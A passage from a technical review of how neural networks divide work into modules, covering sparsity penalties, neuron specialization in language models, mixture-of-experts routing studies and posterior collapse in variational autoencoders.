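In the first dataset, both sources can be at their lowest values at once, so a neuron that adds them needs a large bias. This never happens in the second dataset, and mixing saves energy there. The sources are uncorrelated in both datasets, so correlation can't explain the difference. If (1, 1) and (−1, −1) were nine times as common as the other two combinations in the first dataset, the sources would be strongly correlated, but the energies would still be 4 and 6.

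For two sources, the exact condition is as follows. Measure each source from its average, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best code is modular if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ · ⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²

for every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. Here min is the lowest value in the dataset and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product. In the second dataset, w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. With more sources, the middle term covers every pair. The value of λ plays no part. A simpler condition is enough to guarantee a modular code: every pair of sources must occur in all four combinations of its highest and lowest values.

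Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition on many generated datasets, including one in which deleting a single data point changed the best code from modular to mixed. They then trained nonlinear networks on a variant of the "what" and "where" tasks. The image contained one lit pixel, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When activity and weights were penalized and activity could not go negative, the hidden neurons separated the two variables. Removing the corner combinations from the data made the neurons mix them. Removing the diagonal did not, and adding correlations that kept the corners caused less mixing than removing the corners did.

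The theory assumes perfect recovery, so a combination that almost never occurs counts as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error in the recovery, the best code ignored very rare combinations. The theory is more seriously limited in predicting ordinary networks because only the penalty on activity drives the separation. Many of these networks use ReLU neurons, whose activity can't go negative, and weight decay, which resembles the theory's penalty on weights, but standard training doesn't penalize activity. Without these constraints, the network with the lit pixel did not separate its two variables.

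An experimenter can also mistake a modular code for a mixed one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object's position. If the analysis left out one object, the neurons that encoded it seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two.

### Contexts and low-dimensional inputs

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) examines how the form of the input affects the division of work. In its tasks, the right response to an object depends on the context. For example, a shopper should choose a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one to eat tomorrow.

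Let r be 1 for a ripe banana and 0 for an unripe one, and let c be 0 for today and 1 for tomorrow. No weighted sum of r and c with a threshold gives the right choice. Two ReLU neurons are enough, though:

today's neuron: max(0, r − c)

tomorrow's neuron: max(0, c − r)

One neuron is active only for a ripe banana today and another only for an unripe banana tomorrow, so the sum of their activity is the answer. Each neuron is active in only one context, which Johnston and Fusi call explicit modularity.

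This input is low-dimensional because each variable has its own input line. A high-dimensional input might instead have a line for each of the four combinations, such as "ripe today". A weighted sum of these lines already gives the answer, so the network doesn't need separate groups of neurons.

Johnston and Fusi trained networks with one hidden layer on inputs between these two extremes, usually with three relevant variables and two contexts. Explicit modules formed only when the input was low-dimensional enough, whether the network learned one task per context or many. When the input was high-dimensional, the hidden layer had no modular structure if there were few tasks, but became implicitly modular as tasks were added: the contexts used separate directions in the activity but shared neurons. An experimenter who silenced neurons one by one could miss this separation, as in the networks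 of Saha and colleagues.

Johnston and Fusi give two reasons. First, a single task can often be split in several ways, for example by size instead of by context. Each additional task rules out some of these splits, but a split by context always works, because each task is simple within its context. The second reason is learning speed, which explains why explicit modules disappear as the input becomes higher-dimensional. They separated each input into a low-dimensional and a high-dimensional part, trained a network on each alone, and concluded that explicit modules form when learning from the low-dimensional part is faster. Saxe and colleagues analysed the same kind of race. A network's division of labour therefore depends on how the data were processed before reaching it.

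The benefits of modularity also depend on whether new contexts are related to the old ones. Modular networks learned related contexts faster than unstructured networks did, but unrelated ones more slowly.

In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in networks with built-in modules. They trained recurrent networks on one task, then a second, then the first again. One design had a single group of 50 neurons, and the other had two groups of 25, one for each task. With large initial weights, which lead to high-dimensional activity, the two designs were similar in performance and in how they organised their activity. With small initial weights, the modular design used overlapping directions of activity for similar tasks and separate ones for dissimilar tasks, while the single-group design did not show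 this gradation. Changing the initial weights also changes how a network learns, so dimensionality may not be the only cause.

### Adding competition or a charge for connections

If ordinary training rarely finds a clean division, a designer can add a loss term that favours one. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four modules and makes them compete. For each image, the module with the strongest activity stays on and the others are set to zero. One loss term rewards a clear winner for each image. A second rewards equal use of the modules across images, because the first alone would encourage collapse. Neither term uses class labels.

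To measure specialization, they calculated how much information the winning module gives about an image's class. With four modules, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39:

| Training on 100 image classes | Accuracy | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Penalty on links between modules | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

In the second row, separating the wiring hardly made the modules more specialized, which agrees with Béna and Goodman's result. With competition, classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. The network was not given these groups, so the division followed a pattern in the data.

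The ablation results are less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that won most of its images, then disabled one module at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on that module's classes with the loss on others. In the layer from the table, the difference was 11.0 percentage points with competition and 10.6 with ordinary training, although the information scores differ eighteenfold. In the next layer, it was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 without. Competition clearly changed which module responded to which class in both layers, but it made the network's dependence on those modules much more selective only in the later one.

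Modules can compete for each image only if the designer defines them first. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, defined no modules in advance and penalised connections instead. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and learned five calculations on the same pair of binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). For each calculation, they scored every weight by how much the output changed without it, and kept roughly the top quarter in each layer, excluding weights that had no effect. They then tested whether the remaining subnetwork could do that calculation and whether it could do the others.

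The form of the penalty mattered a great deal. A penalty on the absolute size of weights (L1) produced small subnetworks that did their own calculation almost as well as the full network and did other calculations less well. A penalty on squared size (L2), which corresponds to ordinary weight decay, left much larger subnetworks that preserved their calculation less well and were less specialized in the deeper layers.

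The difference comes from how the two penalties are calculated. The L1 penalty is the same for one weight of 1 as for two weights of 0.5, but the L2 penalty is 1 for the single weight and only 0.5 for the pair, so L2 favours spreading a contribution over several connections. L2 also pushes less on a weight as it shrinks, while L1 keeps pushing equally hard until the weight reaches zero. Two predictions based on "small weights" can therefore differ on whether a skill will be concentrated or spread out.

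In Shi and colleagues' network, specialization developed mainly near the output. In the deepest of the three hidden layers, a score that rises as important weights serve fewer calculations reached 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty, while the first layer remained largely shared. Rossigneux and Haroun found a similar pattern when they moved their competing modules to different layers. Competition reduced accuracy in the first fully connected layer but not in later ones. Early layers extract features that many tasks can use, so dividing them is wasteful. A second reason applies to Shi and colleagues' network, where each calculation had its own output neurons, so the connections closest to those outputs already had a natural task to serve.

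The subnetworks could also be combined without further training. Feeding the addition subnetwork's result into the multiplication subnetwork computed a(a + b), and with the stronger penalties this worked at least as well as the full network did. The full network was trained to produce all five answers side by side, and its architecture had no step for passing a finished answer from one subnetwork to another, so it could not reuse them this way itself.

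### Specialization without built-in modules

Large language models without experts have no designed modules to divide the work, and their training does not penalise the number of active neurons. Han and colleagues found that six such models still used different neurons for different kinds of task. Among the 0.1% of neurons most important for each task, the average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. When they grouped the 46 tasks by overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains (language and three kinds of reasoning) they had taken from neuroscience.

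The separation was sharpest for language. Disabling the neurons important for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%.

The tasks in a domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect topics instead of kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of these words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 differs from the other models in many other ways, but the comparison still makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, as do their direct controls for similarity of meaning.

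Han and colleagues explain this result by interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel can require grammar, logic, an understanding of motives and some physics, all at once. If the same neurons did all of this, the signals could become confused, and learning about one domain could damage what the network had learned about another. This explanation fits the earlier finding that separate wiring can learn faster when tasks conflict, but they did not test it, for example by training models on data in which the domains never occur together.

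The separation is also far from complete. An overlap of 3.0% between domains is still many times what chance would produce, because two random sets that each contain 0.1% of the neurons would share at most about 0.1% of their members. The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early ones. Disabling an entire later layer would therefore probably damage all four domains.

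## What do the experts in a mixture-of-experts language model specialise in?

The language models that Han and colleagues studied have no experts, so specialisation for a kind of task can only occur in scattered neurons. A mixture-of-experts model has hundreds or thousands of experts, and researchers can see which ones the router picks for every token. A designer might expect each expert to specialise in a subject, such as law or medicine. That seems efficient, because a legal text would then use only the parameters that help with law.

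### How the router chooses

A token arrives at each mixture-of-experts layer as a hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents it at that point in the network. The router multiplies h by a weight matrix W to get one score per expert:

z = hW

Under top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest scores process the token. The formula from Jacobs and Jordan's gate turns those k scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. Expert 1 gets a weight of 0.73 and expert 2 gets 0.27. Experts 3 and 4 do not run, so this token does not train them.

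Without load balancing, a router tends to overuse a few experts. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained a 12-layer language model with eight experts per layer, two of them active per token, and did nothing to balance their use. On average across layers, the busiest expert received 45.3% of the assignments. An even split would be 12.5%, and the maximum possible is 50%, because each token must go to two different experts.

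The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which training adds to the prediction loss with a small weight:

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i before it discards all but the top k. With four experts and one expert per token, the loss behaves like this:

| Use of the experts | Shares f | Average probabilities P | Loss |
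|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One favourite | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Collapse | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.80 |

Gradient descent can't act on fᵢ directly because fᵢ is a count. It acts on Pᵢ instead. The gradient of the loss with respect to Pᵢ is N·fᵢ, so gradient descent pushes down the busiest expert's probability hardest.

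### Balancing within a small batch

Both fᵢ and Pᵢ are averages over one batch of text, and this can work against experts for subjects. Suppose four experts have divided the work perfectly between law, medicine, cookery and fiction. The router gives a probability of 0.7 to the right expert for each token and 0.1 to each of the others. A second router is just as decisive but divides tokens by kind of word, and all four kinds are equally common in any text. Their balancing losses are:

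| Batch | Router that divides by subject | Router that divides by kind of word |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts of all four subjects | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Law only | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Both routers use the experts equally over the whole training set. But if each batch covers only one subject, only the first router incurs a penalty, and it does so on every batch.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) offers this argument to explain why experts do not correspond to subjects, but does not test it. The argument depends on how much text the loss averages over. The open model OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which should cover many subjects. However, large training runs split each batch across many processors, and if each processor computes the loss on its own share, the effective batch is much smaller.

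### The dispute before 2026

Early analyses of trained models disagreed about what experts specialise in. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), the papers on Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing followed syntax or token identity (which word or piece of a word the token is), while the papers on DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE found experts for broad subjects, such as coding. The word "cell" in a biology textbook and a prison novel would go to the same experts if routing depended on token identity, but to different experts if it depended on subject.

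The models may really have differed. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE, which leaves less room for them to divide by subject. But the newer studies disagree even about the same models.

### Experts that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that most of the routing goes to the same few experts whatever the subject. They ran three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine areas, such as physics, or business and law. For each layer and area, they averaged the weight the router gave to each expert and listed the k experts with the highest averages.

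The lists were nearly the same for every area. The overlap, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. In the two models with k = 8, lists that differ by one expert score 7/9, or 0.78, so on average fewer than one expert in eight differed.

They then defined a "standing committee" for each layer. Its members had to make the list in more than 80% of the areas and offer the best trade-off between a high average rank and a stable one. These committees were small but took a large share of the routing weight:

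| Model | Routed experts per layer | Layer | Committee members | Share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 19 | 4 | 70.5% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 2 | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 33 | 5 | 67.0% |

Across subjects, tokens such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" reliably went to experts in the committee. Chemical symbols and financial jargon went to many different experts, depending on context.

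However, part of the overlap may only reflect similar tokens going to the same experts. Wang and colleagues measured routing at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end in much the same way whatever their subject.

They repeated the analysis on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, using DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and again found small committees, with between 12% and 66% of the weight. But most of the members were different. In the 14 layers they list for web text, the committees have 28 places in total, and eight are filled by experts that were also on the multiple-choice committee for the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. So there seems to be a common core, but much of each committee depends on the kind of text.

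When Wang and colleagues switched off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. The drop shows that the model depends on these experts. It does not show that the model depends on them more than on others with similar routing weight, because the researchers did not switch off other experts for comparison.

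Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, likewise found that general experts dominate. They gave Mixtral, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model three kinds of task: recognising emotions in television dialogue, answering MMLU questions and solving school mathematics problems. They identified "domain experts" with the score

S = A · (1 − H)

where A is how often the expert is active on the task and H is the router's uncertainty about choosing it. They also looked for "driver experts", whose routing scores have a strong effect on the model's predictions when changed slightly. Both kinds made up a small fraction of the active experts. They mattered more for emotions and mathematics than for MMLU, which is unsurprising, since MMLU is itself a mixture of 57 subjects.

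Multiplying the domain experts' routing scores by a factor such as 0.8 lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy on emotions from 60.8% to 55.6%, and doing the same to the driver experts lowered it to 51.5%. The model clearly uses these experts for the task, but S is calculated from one task at a time, so an expert that is active on every task can also score highly. Showing that an expert specialises in one task requires a comparison across tasks.

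### One narrow job, or many

A high share of the routing weight doesn't reveal what an expert does. To find out, Herbst and colleagues examined every expert in 14 layers of three models. They measured an expert's activity on a token as the size of its output multiplied by its routing weight, and collected the 20 pieces of text in which this peaked highest. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of the expert's job. Some examples:

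| Expert in | Responds to | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Parts of chemical names, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Further pieces of such names |
| ERNIE 4.5, layer 15 | Conjunctions, such as "and" in "boots and the like" | "like", "alike" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal citations | "patents", "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Formatting commands in LaTeX, a typesetting language | Closing brackets |
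| Qwen3, layer 44 | Iranian provinces, counties and districts | Place names, phrases from censuses |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering whole subjects, even when a task occurs in only one subject. For instance, an expert that helps complete legal citations doesn't necessarily help with legal reasoning.

To check the descriptions, they gave a second language model ten texts on which the expert had been active and ten on which other experts had been active, and asked it to tell the two sets apart using only the expert's description. For most experts, the model's F1 score was above 0.8. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

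They also wrote new prompts for 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because OLMoE uses eight of its 64 experts per token and would leave out a randomly chosen one about 87.5% of the time. Since only eight experts run, being among the top eight means little more than being chosen.

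Lasy and colleagues studied some of the same kind of experts and concluded instead that each one serves many unrelated small topics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, most of which respond to something recognisable. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, described each feature in words, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

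They argue that if an expert had a single topic, its 20 features would all fall into one group. The features fell into 10.8 groups on average in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, compared with about 16.6 for 20 features placed at random. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from having one topic. However, one group is a harsh standard, because the features of a purely medical expert might concern anatomy, drugs and diagnosis, which could easily belong to three of the 50 groups.

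Much of the disagreement with Herbst and colleagues probably comes from which texts each study looked at. An expert might respond very strongly to LaTeX brackets and moderately to chess notation, recipes and Norwegian surnames. The 20 texts it responds to most strongly would all contain LaTeX, so a description based on them would mention only brackets. A description based on the features that predict when the router chooses the expert would include all four. Both descriptions would be accurate, but the first would leave out most of what the expert is used for.

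Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics share an expert because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. This agrees with Han and colleagues' explanation for why kinds of reasoning that do occur together use separate neurons. If the explanation is right, related topics would often end up in different experts, whereas a designer dividing experts by subject would put them together.

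### Separating words from their context

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues looked at the neurons inside the experts, which makes it possible to ask whether an expert that serves several subjects does the same thing for all of them. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), they studied six models on nine groups of text: conversation, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as both running text and multiple-choice questions, plus computer code. They scored each neuron by

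I = √( Σ (p·a)² ) · ‖w‖

where p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert on a token, a is the neuron's activity, ‖w‖ is the size of its outgoing weights, and the sum runs over all tokens in the sample. A neuron in an expert that the router passes over contributes nothing.

For each group, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, and samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%. Randomly selected sets would share 6.25% on average.

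Subjects also differ in vocabulary, so this could still be an effect of token identity. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in every sample. This is what remained of the overlap:

| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 72% | 29% |
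| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 86% | 48% |

The last two columns differ by 43 percentage points in Qwen3 and 37 in OLMoE, compared with 50 and 51 for all tokens. They would be nearly equal if only token identity mattered. Token identity therefore explains about a seventh of the difference between subjects in Qwen3 and a quarter in OLMoE, and context explains most of the rest. But only six to eleven different tokens occurred in every sample, including the Chinese samples, and these are probably tokens such as punctuation marks and digits. Nouns and verbs, which carry more of a subject's meaning, could behave differently.

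The router also responds to subjects. For each group of text, Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that held an unusually large share of that group's own neurons. In Qwen3, these were 16% of all experts. They received 40% of the routing on new text from the same group and 14% on text from other groups. The preference was much weaker in an older Qwen model, where the corresponding shares were 27% and 23%.

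When two subjects use the same expert, they often use different neurons in it. The overlap between groups in Qwen3 was 16%, but it could have been as high as 29% if every expert had ranked its neurons in the same order for all subjects.

### Why the same model looks specialized and unspecialized

Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and versions of OLMoE. One study found almost the same experts in every subject, and the other found experts that receive nearly three times as much of the routing from their own kind of text. Several differences in the studies' designs could help explain why their results differ.

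The standing-committee study looked at a single token at the end of each prompt, while Zhou and colleagues added up activity over whole documents. The standing-committee study also compared similar subjects, such as physics and chemistry, using only multiple-choice questions. Zhou and colleagues compared code with Chinese and medicine, and found that format itself has a large effect. Within a subject, running text and multiple-choice questions shared only 35% of their most important neurons on average. Using a single format removes this source of variation, so the subjects look more alike.

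The two studies also summarise routing differently. Overlap between top-k lists ignores every expert below the top k, and some of those may well strongly prefer one subject. For example, an expert that handles 2% of all tokens but 15% of legal ones would be a legal specialist by most standards, but it might never rank in the top k.

The evidence still conflicts on how much of the work general experts do. Settling this would require recording routing at every token on a single set of prompts and running ablations that compare committee members with other experts of similar routing weight.

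In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden states that routers use to choose experts in models that process both text and images. They measured how often a hidden state's nearest neighbours had the same label. For text, neighbours matched more often by part of speech than by source dataset. For image patches, they matched most often by dataset, and much less often by colour or position in the picture.

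Some experts also specialised by subject, at least for images. In one layer of a Qwen model, Marsili and colleagues identified experts for medicine, mathematics and satellite or aerial images using only the router's weights, by finding the words that each expert's weights most resembled. Images from each field mostly used the matching experts. X-rays and aerial photographs differ in texture and many other ways besides subject, so some of this specialisation may reflect low-level features. But within a single dataset, pairs of everyday objects with related meanings also shared more experts than unrelated pairs did.

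The router can only assign inputs to experts based on differences in the hidden states it receives. In text, the strongest local differences seem to be grammatical, while in images they seem to follow the subject. Predictions of what experts will specialise in might therefore be more accurate if they start from the hidden states rather than a list of subjects.

### Does it matter what the router learns?

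If the division of work were important for efficiency, a model whose router had learned nothing should do much worse. Researchers have long used fixed assignments as a baseline. In 2021, for example, Roller and colleagues replaced the learned router with a hash, a fixed rule that sends each token to an expert. Mohamud and colleagues compared several alternatives in otherwise identical models. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

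| Routing | Accuracy at choosing the right ending of a passage | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 33.3% | 33.6 |
| New random choice every time | 32.8% | 34.6 |
| Random router, frozen at the start | 38.9% | 27.0 |
| Part of the hidden state used directly as scores | 39.0% | 27.4 |
| Learned router | 38.5% | 26.7 |

When experts were chosen at random each time, no expert could specialize, and the model did slightly worse than one without experts. Consistently sending similar tokens to the same experts clearly matters. But a router with random weights that stayed frozen did almost as well as a learned one.

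This happens because the earlier layers are still learning, and they can change a token's hidden state until the frozen router sends it somewhere useful. In the fourth row, the network similarly learned to put the information needed for routing into the numbers that serve as scores. Removing the router's parameters therefore moved the ability to route into the rest of the network. This is localization on a small scale, and it didn't require a separate routing module.

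Routing tokens by a hash is a stricter test, because training can't change which expert a token gets. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tried a hash that assigns tokens by their position in the text, so an expert cannot specialize in any word or subject. Perplexity was 36.0, compared with 33.9 to 34.7 for their own learned routers and 32.8 for a standard learned router. A frozen random version of their own router reached 35.0.

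The small loss from giving up content-based routing altogether is weak evidence about whether routing matters, because their experts hardly improved on having none. In these small models, with at most 84 million parameters, a version with no experts and the same amount of computation per token reached 34.5, in the middle of the range for their learned routers. A bad assignment therefore had little benefit to destroy. They also ran the hash and the frozen router only once each. The larger gaps in Mohamud and colleagues' table are better evidence.

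Even a good router does not always choose the best experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) studied four trained models and compared the router's choice of experts for each token with other sets that need the same computation. The router chose well on tokens that the models predicted confidently. On the uncertain tokens that decide whether a hard piece of reasoning succeeds, its scores did not predict which experts would do best, and better sets were consistently available.

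The paper traces this to the training objective. The prediction loss evaluates only the experts that ran, and the balancing loss depends only on totals, so neither compares the chosen route with the alternatives for that token. Retraining just the last layer's router, with all experts frozen, changed how often two of the models solved competition mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. Similarly, Hu and colleagues improved the DeepSeek model's accuracy on emotions from 60.8% to 62.4% by raising the routing scores of their domain experts, without any training.

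The efficiency argument therefore has the same problem here as with routers that select one module at a time, because a better expert can't take over a skill if the router doesn't select that expert.

### When routing settles

The 2024 OpenMoE paper reported that routing settles early in training, which could help explain why token identity matters so much. At that stage, a hidden state may contain little besides the token itself, so the router would have to divide tokens by identity.

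Zhou and colleagues followed both experts and neurons through the training of OLMoE and OpenMoE. They ranked them by importance for each kind of text and compared the rankings in successive saved versions of the model:

| Median correlation between successive versions | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of experts | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Ranking of neurons | 0.939 | 0.842 |

These small changes accumulated, and the correlation between neuron rankings in the first and last saved versions from the main phase of training was only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. An expert's importance is a sum over many neurons, and sums tend to be steadier than their parts, so we should expect some difference between the rows. But neurons also changed rank between versions in which at most 5% of the routing had shifted, and most of those changes in rank occurred within experts.

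An expert's share of the work can stay much the same for most of training while its internal computation is still changing. An early lead may determine which expert handles a group of tokens but not how it processes them. Differences between subjects also appear early. After 20 billion tokens, a small part of a modern training run, samples from the same subject already shared many more important neurons than samples from different subjects.

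Later training changes much less. The largest shift came when developers first fine-tuned the models on example answers, and after that the median correlations for both experts and neurons were above 0.99. Specialisation does not always settle early, though. In the bilingual model described earlier, the router's initial division by category weakened after the eighth pass through the data.

### What "one expert per subject" gets right

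Experts come to differ from one another and the model benefits from it, as a designer who expected one expert per subject would have predicted. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) explains that if different inputs did not go to different experts, the experts would become copies of each other and waste their parameters. Some experts also favour some subjects. In Qwen3 this preference is strong enough to be useful for choosing which experts to inspect or retrain.

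Experts can avoid duplicating each other along many different lines, so it was a mistake to assume that an efficient division has to follow subjects. The same paper concludes that, without an explicit objective, there is no reason to expect what the router treats as similar to match what a human would. Having one expert per subject is also not an especially efficient use of capacity. Suppose grammar and common words take up 10 units of capacity and each of four subjects takes up 5. Four subject experts that each also handle grammar and common words need 4 × 15 = 60 units. One shared expert for grammar and common words plus four subject experts need only 10 + 4 × 5 = 30, as long as each token can use two experts.

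This corrected calculation predicts something like the standing committee. It also led DeepSeek-V2-Lite's designers to add two shared experts that process every token, so that the routed experts would be free to specialize. Yet Wang and colleagues found their largest committee share on MMLU, 70.5%, among that model's routed experts. Even allowing for the problem of measuring at the last token, it seems that adding shared experts for common work did not keep that work out of the routed experts. Designers who want experts that specialize in subjects may have to train for them directly, as EMO's developers did by changing how the model was pretrained.

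## How do an encoder and a decoder divide the work?

In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder turns the input into an internal code and the decoder produces the output from that code. A translation system might encode an English sentence and decode the result into German. In an autoencoder, the output is a copy of the input, so the code has to describe the input well enough to rebuild it. Every input passes through both modules, with no gate to choose between them, but some parts of the work can often be done by either one. For example, either the encoder or the decoder could change English word order into German word order.

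The loss of a variational autoencoder, unlike most, puts a price on communication between modules, which gives the efficiency argument its clearest quantitative form.

### The price of using the code

For each input x, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x). Training draws a code z from this distribution, and the decoder gives a probability p(x|z) to the original input. A fixed distribution p(z), the prior, describes codes without reference to any input. The loss is

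L(x) = average of −log p(x|z) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

where the average runs over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term is the cost of describing the input to someone who already has the code. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( q(z|x) / p(z) ), and it is zero only if the encoder outputs the prior. With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits, and the second is the price of the code.

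Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, worked out what this price implies for a strong decoder. The prior and the decoder together imply a probability p(x) for each input, and a distribution p(z|x) over the codes that could have produced it. Since p(z)·p(x|z) = p(x)·p(z|x), the same loss can be written as

L(x) = −log p(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

Averaged over the data, the first term cannot fall below the entropy, the smallest average number of bits that can describe the data. If the decoder can reach the entropy without the code, there is a solution in which p(z|x) equals the prior, the encoder outputs the prior for every input, and the second term is zero. No other solution has a lower loss, and one that uses the code can equal its loss only if the encoder matches p(z|x) exactly, which practical encoders rarely do.

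Suppose each picture is a row of eight pixels, all black or all white with equal probability. The entropy is 1 bit. One decoder predicts each pixel separately. The other is autoregressive, meaning it also receives the earlier pixels when it predicts the next one.

| Decoder | Bits without the code | Bits with a one-bit code for the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts pixels separately | 8 | 1 for the code + 0 for the pixels |
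| Autoregressive | 1 | 1 for the code + 0 for the pixels |

The autoregressive decoder needs 1 bit for the first pixel and none for the others, so the code doesn't reduce its total. If a slightly imprecise encoder adds 0.1 bits, using the code raises the autoregressive network's loss from 1 bit to 1.1, but it still lowers the other network's loss by 6.9 bits. When a variational autoencoder stops using its code, researchers call this posterior collapse, and it is most common with strong autoregressive decoders.

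The argument also implies what the code will contain if the decoder is strong in some respects and weak in others. Chen and colleagues gave their decoder a small window of neighbouring pixels, enough to model texture but not overall shape. On handwritten digits, the code carried 19.2 bits on average, compared with 37.3 bits in the same network with a decoder that predicts pixels separately. Pictures decoded from the smaller code had the right overall shape but sometimes a different stroke width. On small colour photographs, the code kept less detail about shape as the window grew, and it often left out part of the colour, which is easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. When the window showed only shades of grey, the code kept more of the colour.

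This is strong evidence for the efficiency argument, because changes to one module moved particular kinds of information into or out of the other module's code, in the predicted direction. Shape had to be in the code, since a small window can't capture it. The results for texture and colour are more informative, because these could have gone in the code or been left to the decoder. Chen and colleagues caution that the prediction holds only when training gets close to the minimum of the loss. They also trained with "free bits", which keeps the penalty on the code from pushing its information below a set minimum.

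### The encoder that falls behind

A rival account is that the code goes unused because of the order in which the modules learn. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, start from the second form of the loss. At first, neither module connects codes with inputs. Then the decoder begins to use the code, so p(z|x) moves away from the prior, but the encoder learns more slowly and still outputs nearly the same distribution for every input. The mismatch between p(z|x) and the encoder's output raises the loss, and training can reduce it by making the decoder ignore the code. After that, the encoder has almost nothing to learn from, even if a better solution exists.

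In a small network whose code was a single number, both p(z|x) and the encoder's distribution could be computed. Early in training, the average of p(z|x) began to differ between inputs, while the average of the encoder's distribution stayed near zero for all of them. Later, the differences in p(z|x) disappeared.

Their remedy was to train the encoder harder. Before each update of the decoder, they updated the encoder until the loss stopped improving, which usually took 30 to 100 updates. They went back to ordinary training once the code's information about the input stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. The architecture and the loss stayed the same. These are the results on two collections of text, in nats per text (a nat is about 1.44 bits):

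| | Yahoo, ordinary training | Yahoo, extra encoder training | Yelp, ordinary training | Yelp, extra encoder training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the code | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Estimate of −log p(x) | 329.0 | 328.2 | 358.3 | 356.9 |
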